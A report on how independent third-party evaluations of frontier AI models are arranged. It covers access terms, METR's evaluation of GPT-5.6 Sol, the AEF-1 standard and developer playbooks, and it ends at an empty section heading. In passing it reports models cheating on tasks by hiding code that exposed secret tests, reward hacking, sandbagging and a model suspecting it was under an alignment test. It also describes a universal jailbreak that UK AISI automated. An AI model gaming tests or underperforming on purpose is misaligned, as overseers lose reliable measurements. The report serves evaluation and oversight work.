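# Operating conditions and standards for independent third-party AI evaluations

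## What a third-party evaluation is and how it is arranged

A third-party AI evaluation is a test or review of an AI model, or of the company that built it (the developer), by an organisation that neither built the model nor is buying it. Most of these evaluations concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Evaluators look mainly for severe dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or a tendency to deceive the people who supervise it. Nonprofits, private firms and government institutes do this work. They need the developer's cooperation to evaluate a model before its release, so an evaluation usually begins with a negotiation.

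The terms first, second and third party come from quality auditing in other industries. A developer that tests its own model is the first party. A customer is the second party, such as a bank that tries out a chatbot before offering it to account holders. The third party is not involved in the sale.

Developers test their own models and know things about them that no outsider knows, but they also have launch dates to meet. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that commercial pressure can push internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off too early, and that outsiders bring expertise and scepticism that a close-knit team may lack. They have some evidence that outside testing helps, since government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But a good result should not be read as a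 certificate, because UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young to give confident assurances that a system is safe.

### Evaluation, assessment and audit

People in the field use "evaluation", "verification" and "assessment" loosely. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation operating it. Verification is narrower and means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An assessment can include either or both.

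In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims so that other people can trust that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues add that auditing a frontier developer takes deep access to non-public information. A team that puts two thousand chemistry questions to a public chatbot has therefore evaluated the model but not audited its developer. To audit the developer, the team would also need criteria, such as the company's own safety policy, and enough of the internal records to check whether the company met those criteria.

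### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation is a good case to follow because METR (2026) described its terms as well as its results.

It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, a promise to keep what it learned confidential. OpenAI published extracts from its agreements with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One extract says the evaluator may use its work for research and academic publication, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. The outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date count as confidential, including those of special testing versions that may never be released.

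Evaluators prepare before the model arrives because they may have little time afterwards. UK AISI designs and reviews its experiments and drafts its report in advance. To guard against leaks, METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model writes (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual refusals. METR accessed both through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding software, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

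METR then started on its standard set of software tasks, whose difficulty it measures by how long each one takes a person. The main result is the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR could not measure this reliably because the model cheated so often. In some submissions, the model hid code that exposed a task's secret tests. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of its estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company whose model it was testing.

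The draft then went to OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve it. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. METR told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR then published the report on its own website. Developers often also summarize such work in the "system card" they release with a new model to describe its abilities and risks.

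### The six terms

Every such arrangement settles six things, whether or not anyone writes them all down: model access, information, time, money, choice of method and control of publication. Model access is the most technical and needs its own terms, which are defined below.

Information covers what the evaluator learns apart from the model's outputs, such as the developer's internal test results or details of training. It can come as documents, conversations with staff, or assurances without evidence. When METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, OpenAI assured it that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that METR knew of every technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR had not verified these assurances. It listed them in its report and assumed for the assessment that they were true.

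Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for an evaluation and often get only days. UK AISI expects a light round of automated tests to take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and its most thorough work with human experts to take several weeks.

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, with direct payment or credit for using its models, and no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline compensation. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies.

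Evaluations differ in who designs the test. OpenAI often lets outside teams apply their own methods. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it designed and ran the experiments itself and asked outside assessors to criticise them, because few organisations other than the big developers have the infrastructure to run such tests. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to the assessors' comments.

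The last term is control of publication, and the METR case shows how much it can matter. The developer may be able to veto publication or only to remove (redact) certain details, or the evaluator may be free to publish what it likes. The terms also affect one another. For example, full access is of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to use it.

### What the evaluator can see and do

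With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. For example, a team might ask a model several hundred virology questions and grade the answers. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators get only black-box access.

Grey-box access opens part of the model. The evaluator might see, for instance, the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. If the model got a virology question wrong, those numbers could reveal that the right answer came a close second. Grey-box access can also mean permission to fine-tune the model, that is, to give it a short round of extra training on chosen examples. (Brundage and colleagues put fine-tuning under a separate heading, "outside-the-box" access, together with training data, source code and internal documents.)

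White-box access lets evaluators examine the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A researcher could record the network's internal activity during a test and look for a pattern that appears only when the model detects that it is being tested.

Evaluations also differ in which version of the model the evaluator gets. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and evaluators can't learn what the model knows from a refusal. Some therefore ask for a helpful-only model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI gave one to a panel of biology experts when it was preparing to release GPT-5. The experts tested their own scenarios and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice. Testing the public version instead shows whether the safeguards hold.

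Many current models also write out long reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator who can read it may catch things that the final answer doesn't show. The standard example is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reasoning may show that the model chose to give a wrong answer.

Elicitation is the attempt to get a model to perform as well as it can. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators who do it badly may seriously misjudge a model. A model that fails a programming task after a one-line instruction may pass once it has a worked example, somewhere to run its code and a few more attempts. But evaluators will overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the tasks they later use for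 scoring, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

The harness (or scaffold) is the software, tools and settings through which a model runs during a test. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the harness hardly mattered early on because many evaluators treated models like chatbots. It can matter a great deal for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer. METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's own harness, but the estimate fell below one hour in OpenAI's Codex harness. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks were not identical, but the gap is large. The lower result in OpenAI's harness is a little surprising, since one might expect the developer's own software to suit its model best.

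### From informal pilots to routine testing

These arrangements are recent. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit in which METR began. The team there also tested Anthropic's model Claude. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that the team would need both kinds of access before anyone could reliably judge the model's riskier abilities.

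In *Clarifying METR's auditing role* (2024), METR responded to people who had come to think of it as an auditor. It said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release, and it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR's access has since improved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the final version and a version without refusals, but it still had no guaranteed right to publish all its conclusions.

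Governments entered the field in November 2023, when Britain's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) began building its testing team. Within about a year it had run several pre-release tests and signed an agreement with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science formed in November 2024 and has ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

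By the end of 2024, pre-release testing was becoming routine at the companies that took part. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* describes outside testing organisations and both government institutes as part of the company's existing process. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. It produced twelve in partnership with the developer and three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model shortly before its release. In late 2026, some evaluators began to work inside the companies.

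### The evaluators and the dispute over terms

There are still few established evaluators, and most specialise. METR, which is funded mainly by donations, measures what AI agents can do and whether a developer could detect and contain one that misbehaved. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests to see what they miss, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The British and American institutes test models on behalf of their governments and can draw on national-security expertise that private groups lack.

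These evaluators mostly work by invitation. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, usually through contracts that outsiders never see. Views differ on who should set the terms of an evaluation and how demanding those terms should be. The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading developers, advises in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Britain's institute wants helpful-only models, fine-tuning and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff. A group of independent evaluators has published a minimum standard, AEF-1.

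## A minimum set by evaluators: the AEF-1 standard

An evaluator that refuses a developer's terms may achieve very little. For example, a developer might offer a biosecurity group three days with a new model and keep a veto over the report. If the group refuses, the developer can make the same offer to another group, which may accept because it needs the money or thinks three days are better than none. The developer can then launch the model with a system card that mentions outside testing. The first group learns nothing about the model and may not be invited again. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies in the absence of uniform rules.

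A shared minimum is meant to change this. If every capable evaluator refuses terms below the same minimum, the developer can't find one who will accept less, much as an employer can't undercut a wage that every worker in a trade insists on. A shared minimum also helps readers. Once the conditions are listed publicly, an evaluator that follows the list but accepts less has to say which conditions it did without, so even readers who know nothing about AI contracts can see what was missing. Readers would benefit even if some evaluators kept accepting poor terms. The bargaining argument is weaker because it fails as soon as one capable evaluator accepts less.

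### The Forum and its members

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, set out to write such a minimum. Transluce, the nonprofit now reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The Forum planned to release the standard at its public launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's event notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*. The standard, AEF-1 or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, by Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues, came out on 4 December 2025. Conrad Stosz, its first author, is the Forum's chair and Transluce's head of governance, and was once acting director of CAISI, the American government's testing centre.

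*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the Forum: Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND, Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which is directed by Miles Brundage, who also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*. The Forum had twelve members by November 2026, according to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which critically examines who funds and staffs them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also reports that the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, endorsed key provisions of the standard.

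Fewer organisations have visibly adopted AEF-1 than belong to the AI Evaluator Forum. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), the Forum cites three early adopters, all of them founding members: Transluce, in a report on how chatbots behave around mental health; METR, in its *Frontier Risk Report*; and SecureBio, in its published principles. Adoption by evaluators outside the Forum would be better evidence for the standard, as would a promise by developers to offer its terms to anyone who tests their models. The letter gives no example of either.

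### What the standard requires

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, including a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. Its clauses describe a completed evaluation, so at the end of a project the evaluator can mark whether each one is true. One clause about the developer, which AEF-1 calls the "system provider," reads, "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator."

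SecureBio helped write AEF-1, and its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how it applies the standard under each of five headings. The document covers every assessment SecureBio conducts, so it shows what the clauses mean for an organisation that tests models before release.

**Access and resources.** *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum as open-ended query access, enough computing power for repeated and exploratory testing, and enough time to be thorough. Open-ended queries let the evaluator follow up on its findings, which it can't do if the developer only runs an agreed list of questions. Exploratory testing matters because first attempts often go wrong. For example, if an agent fails forty tasks because of a broken file-reading tool, the evaluator has to fix the tool and rerun all forty.

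AEF-1 recommends but does not require access to the model's internals, so black-box access can be enough to meet the minimum. Evaluators may also need information they cannot get by querying the model. AEF-1 covers the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the training process and data, the developer's internal test results, and known vulnerabilities.

Whether an evaluator needs to fine-tune a model depends on the question. Prompts are enough to test whether the public version refuses dangerous requests. To find out what a criminal could do after fine-tuning a model with downloadable weights, the evaluator will have to do some fine-tuning itself.

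SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a helpful-only version without safety filters. If the developer refuses, SecureBio may still continue the assessment, but if it thinks its access was too limited to judge some aspect of the model, it says so in its public report.

AEF-1 forbids the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator only has to disclose other potential conflicts of interest, such as a competitor's stake in the evaluator or staff who also work for the developer.

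An evaluator may still take a developer's money. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its work and accepts no funding for other assessments. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, a rule it lists as part of following AEF-1. But an evaluator with a fixed fee may still want the next contract. A California legislator told Jefferson Public Radio, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can itself be a conflict of interest.

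**Autonomy over analysis.** The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information. This clause would rule out some useful work, such as the gpt-oss review, because the outsiders who criticised OpenAI's tests didn't control the methods.

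**Transparent methods and results.** Readers need enough detail to interpret a score. SecureBio reports which tests it ran and with which harness, tools and settings. It also reports which versions of the model it had and for how long. If it lacked enough access or time, it explains how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. For example, "the model failed most of our virology tasks" should reassure a reader less if the team had two days and the model kept refusing to answer.

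**Protection of sensitive information.** A detailed report on a biology test could teach somebody how to do harm, so SecureBio withholds hazardous information. It also withholds protected intellectual property. To decide what is hazardous, it uses a reference set called BioTIER, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both. Developers may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material matters to its conclusions.

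This last disclosure is important because readers can't judge a gap without knowing what it affects. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, a much broader right than the one SecureBio describes, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The redaction right therefore did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome opinion, although readers still have to take METR's word for what the redactions covered.

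### Where SecureBio goes further

SecureBio keeps some of its tasks as a holdout set, which it shares with nobody outside the organisation. Suppose a model gets 80% on the tasks that developers have seen and 55% on hidden tasks of the same difficulty. The model most likely learned the visible tasks, or something very close to them, in training. SecureBio regularly compares models' scores on the two sets to look for this. It also puts canary strings (unusual sequences of characters that are easy to search for) in its tests, and checks whether any tasks have leaked onto the internet.

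It also has further protections for the tasks it runs for developers. Developers may not train on any part of the tests, and they don't receive the solutions. It reports only overall statistics, so a developer can't identify the tasks its model failed and train for them. This also prevents outsiders from checking individual tasks, but I think that is a reasonable trade-off for biology, where many of the tasks are too hazardous to publish anyway.

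Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It did this for GPT-5.5. If it finds a mistake or changes its mind, it publishes a correction. It may decline an evaluation if the protections against misuse of its tests are inadequate.

It is hard for an evaluator to keep the promise to publish without the developer's cooperation. Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where it needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. SecureBio's practices are compatible with these terms as long as Anthropic gives permission. If Anthropic refused, there might be no report, and therefore no checklist where readers could see that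 a condition had not been met. AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, so it can do little about an evaluation that never becomes public.

### Objections and replies

Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves, and its questions leave gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes several, including one in the question about employment, which covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. The question misses someone who left such a company last month, finished a consulting contract with one or has a job offer from one. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

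These gaps have already mattered. During an assessment of Anthropic, the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman found no mention of the earlier job in the report's checklist.

However, AEF-1 also has a general clause requiring evaluators to clearly disclose any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, and a job offer surely counts. In the Anthropic case, METR reported the job talks in its own disclosure section, which is Bak-Coleman's source, so readers could learn about them despite the narrow question. The *Frontier Risk Report* supports the critics better, because there the general clause doesn't seem to have made up for the gap in the checklist. A second version of AEF-1 could fix this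 quite easily by asking about the past few years and about job offers.

Competitors pose a similar problem. AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under evaluation, but it doesn't expressly forbid control by a rival that would gain from a bad result. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. An investment isn't control, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

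An evaluator that depends on invitations for future access has a reason to be gentle even if nobody threatens it, and no checklist question will easily solve that. Bak-Coleman also objects that the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. These connections give outsiders a reason for doubt, but they don't show that any evaluator changed a result. To address part of the problem, the Forum's September letter calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Someone other than the evaluator could also check the declarations, which is the idea behind accreditation.

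The word "sufficient" is also difficult to apply. AEF-1 largely leaves evaluators to judge whether they had enough access and time, and two honest teams could disagree about whether the same week with the same model was enough. The standard is vague for a good reason. Testing a chatbot's medical advice and searching for hidden sabotage need very different access, so a fixed list would require too much for the first or too little for the second.

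*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) offers a partial solution for evaluators who work inside companies. The two sides agree on access rights before the review begins, so that the developer can't restrict access halfway through or block questions about a worrying result. The same approach could work for ordinary evaluations. If the evaluator also published the agreement, readers could compare what the developer promised with what it delivered. Graded scales such as the Access Levels are another way to make "sufficient" more definite.

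Adan and colleagues raise the more basic problem that AEF-1 assumes evaluators already have enough access to assess something. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and the three published joint testing exercises of the international network of government institutes. In the African projects, local researchers often supplied data, languages and test questions while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing power and the models. Projects whose researchers designed the evaluation but didn't control these resources never had more than partial independence. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. A checklist could show this dependence in a report, but it couldn't give the Kenyan team a way to repeat the test.

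Finally, a published minimum can become the most that developers will provide, since a developer that has met it can refuse a request for more and still describe the evaluation as meeting the standard. The risk is greatest for model access, where open-ended queries can be enough to meet AEF-1. Most evaluators already have black-box access, so the access requirement adds little to what developers already provide.

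The Forum's members have gone beyond the minimum. SecureBio added its own practices, and less than a year after publishing AEF-1, the Forum called for embedded evaluators to have the same level of access as a company's highly privileged employees. In its letter, the Forum cites AEF-1 as one example of the terms that credible evaluations need and says "far more work" is necessary. But a developer negotiating a contract, or a government writing a rule, could still adopt the minimum and leave out the recommendations.

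## Assessments fitted to purpose: the developers' standards

AEF-1 sets the same minimum requirements for every evaluation. The leading developers prefer to fit each assessment to its purpose. They ask what an outsider could add to the tests they already run, then provide what that work requires. The fullest account of this approach is *Third-Party Assessments*, an August 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. It is separate from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI has since published its own terms for outside testers and a guide to running and reporting the tests.

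### The developers' case

Developers' safety policies usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra protections. One example is the ability to give substantial help to someone making a chemical weapon. The Frontier Model Forum thinks an outsider may only need to check selected internal results for a model far below every threshold. A model near or above a threshold might also need tests that outsiders design.

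Developers have practical reasons for not giving every model an in-depth outside assessment. Their own staff know the system and how they built it, while outsiders have to learn much of this from scratch. Each extra person with access to confidential material could leak it. Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, so requiring deep testing of every model would use up their time on models that raise no concern. The Frontier Model Forum therefore says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it.

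This is a reasonable way to ration a scarce resource, but it depends on knowing which models are dangerous. That knowledge usually comes from the developer's own tests. If they miss a dangerous ability, the model will appear far from the threshold and get only a light external check.

### What outsiders are for

The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. OpenAI sorts its own outside assessments into three forms that roughly match these functions.

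**Confirmation** means checking the developer's work. The assessor might rerun some of the developer's tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a threshold. Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just short of being able to do AI research by itself. A rerun might reveal a mistake in the scoring code, or show that the score jumps when someone rewords the prompt. To rerun a test, the assessor needs nearly the same version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which can be hard to get.

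An assessor can also review a test's method without running the test. The review may find, for example, that a quiz about pathogens measures general knowledge of microbiology and reveals little about whether a model could help make a weapon. Such a review is most useful early, when the developer can still change the test, but it won't catch errors that only appear when the test runs.

In the broadest kind of confirmation, reviewers examine the whole argument from the test results to the decision that a model is safe enough to release. They look for bad reasoning, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. But they work from documents that describe how the developer meant its safeguards to work, so even a well-reasoned argument can rely on a safeguard that fails in use.

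OpenAI's main example of confirmation is the gpt-oss review. The outside reviewers spent several weeks on the test records and the details of the extra training, then recommended changes. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. This is good practice for any review where the developer controls the tests, because readers can see where the reviewers and the developer disagreed.

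**Robustness** means testing the developer's safety claims by different methods. For GPT-5, outside groups used their own tests of hacking, scheming, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks. If their results agree with the developer's, the conclusion is more credible because the two sets of tests are unlikely to share the same flaw. Robustness also includes adversarial testing, where people try to break the safeguards, for instance by gradually weakening them over a long conversation. The Frontier Model Forum reports that such testing often finds that safety training is shallow and harmful abilities are still accessible.

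Although the report is about third parties, it oddly allows sufficiently independent teams inside the company to do some of this work. Those teams may well find problems, but they work for the developer and so are not third parties.

**Supplementation** means adding expertise or staff that the company lacks. A virologist might design a test for the developer to use internally, or try the model and score its advice, as the biology experts did for GPT-5. This can greatly improve the developer's tests, but it gives the public much less of an independent check. "Outside experts" in a system card could mean any of the three functions, so the developer should specify which one.

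### Choosing assessors and giving them access

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to choose assessors who are skilled in testing AI, know the particular risk, and had no part in developing the model. Assessors should also prove that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. How much they receive depends on the purpose of the assessment. To confirm a result, an assessor may need the model and the records of the original test, while an independent evaluation usually requires more hands-on work with the model.

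The Frontier Model Forum is cautious about access even for independent evaluations. It says a representative version of the model and existing documents may be sufficient, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". UK AISI and SecureBio routinely ask for such a version in dangerous fields.

In practice, OpenAI has gone further than this cautious wording. By default, it gives testers models it intends to release, with deeper access when an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, the biology and hacking testers had versions with and without safeguards, and several groups could read the chain of thought. Where necessary, OpenAI also agreed to retain no data from the tests. This matters to evaluators such as SecureBio, whose hidden questions lose their value if a developer keeps a copy.

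The rule of giving assessors only the minimum necessary information works better for some secrets than for others. Someone testing whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests doesn't need the model's weights. But an assessor looking for problems that the developer overlooked can't say in advance which documents will matter, and may not know they exist. The developer then has to decide which documents are necessary, and it may withhold relevant ones because it is unaware of the problems they would reveal.

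### Payment and publication

OpenAI's payment terms meet one of AEF-1's requirements, since no payment depends on the result. Its publication terms are much further from what evaluators want. OpenAI reviews reports for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality before it approves them. This review can catch mistakes, such as a test run on the wrong version of the model, but a developer could also use it to dispute the evaluator's interpretation. For example, if a safeguard fails in three attacks out of twenty and the evaluator calls that a serious weakness, the developer might object that the description is inaccurate.

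The contract extracts also treat the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract as confidential, so an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had agreed to. One extract ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will probably be obsolete.

In its defence, OpenAI points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular published after OpenAI reviewed them. These reports show that OpenAI does approve detailed outside work, but they can't show how many others it turned down, or whether an evaluator softened a sentence to get approval.

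### What a test result should come with

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook, which is about measurement, is the most demanding of these documents. The right harness depends on the claim a test is meant to support, and OpenAI argues that readers can't interpret a score unless they know that claim and which harness the evaluator used.

To find out the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user would plausibly have. On OpenAI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that preserved the important parts of a long session as the session went on. An evaluator whose harness lacked that feature would have underestimated the model.

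To compare models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use the same harness, or the same small set of harnesses, for every model. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good example. When METR expanded its tasks and changed the software that ran them, it announced the change and retested models.

A test of safeguards should use the strongest attack the expected attacker could manage. UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern, known as a universal jailbreak, that got harmful answers from GPT-5.5 across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically at every turn. Typing in prompts by hand might have made the safeguards look stronger than they were. OpenAI also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming the attacker has an unrealistically large budget.

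Budgets also affect the results of ability tests. When UK AISI raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance on its cyber range improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says that evaluators should report a score that is still rising with budget as a lower bound. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $20 and the success rate is 2%, a criminal could expect to succeed for about $1,000.

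The playbook asks evaluators to check for five problems every time they run a test:

- **Reward hacking:** The model gets credit through a shortcut. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 once METR discounted the successes that came from cheating.
- **Refusals:** The model declines a task it could have done. The report should say how many results this affected.
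- **Contamination:** The model saw the answers in training or can find them online. Besides keeping tasks private, as SecureBio does, evaluators can check whether the model can recite details of a task before solving it.
- **Broken problems:** The task has a missing file, a wrong answer key or some other fault that makes the score meaningless.
- **Sandbagging:** The model does badly on purpose.

The sandbagging check shows why a score may not be enough. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high marks might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but it may have done so because it thought it was being tested. In 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, while none of the comparison samples did.

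OpenAI wants reports to disclose the claim, the content of the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. This list is more specific than AEF-1's requirement of transparent methods, and evaluators would do well to adopt it. However, it omits who paid for the work, what access the evaluator requested but didn't get, and whether the developer reviewed the text. The list is also "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and the playbook doesn't specify who decides whether a concern justifies withholding information.

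OpenAI also asks anyone measuring its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, since many users will work that way. This is a sensible minimum, but evaluators should try other harnesses too, because METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was lower in Codex. The playbook also suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. Rivals might reasonably object, because a harness built by OpenAI could suit OpenAI's models best.

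The playbook leaves open the large question of how outsiders should test for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions.

### What the developer still decides

These documents give an evaluator almost no rights that a developer couldn't withhold. The developer decides whether to invite anyone, whom to choose, what the assessment is for and how much access it needs. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the developer also decides whether the evaluator can publish.

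The Frontier Model Forum says that its report describes what companies do and doesn't prescribe standards, which did not yet exist. But the next month, it recommended the report to NIST, the American standards agency, as a source for a national standard on AI testing, so the report can't be defended as only a description. The Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) argues convincingly for separate guidance on general-purpose AI. An X-ray classifier for pneumonia has a narrow job with well-understood risks, while nobody can list in advance everything that a general-purpose model might do. But that doesn't mean the guidance should leave developers as much discretion as they have now.

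OpenAI also wants its playbook to inform official standards. According to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write criteria third parties can use to check whether companies meet standards. The Frontier Model Forum promised to explain how its three functions relate to testing standards in other industries, but its *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, includes no such document.

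Another reply is that the field is too young for fixed rules. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when researchers complained that OpenAI's first embedded evaluators had too little access, the company answered that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It makes sense not to fix the methods, since a test that works today may be useless in a year, but the field's youth is a poor reason for a company to keep a veto over publication. Deciding whether a company may block an unflattering report doesn't require a mature science of AI testing, and the AI Evaluator Forum already demands full editorial control for embedded evaluators.

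A limited right of redaction can meet the best argument for developer control, the need to protect secrets, without giving developers a veto over the whole report. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Under its September 2026 principles, developers should have time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Apollo Research's November 2026 terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

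Developers have also given up a little of their freedom to do without outside evaluators. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, NPR reported.

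## Auditing the whole company: graded levels of assurance

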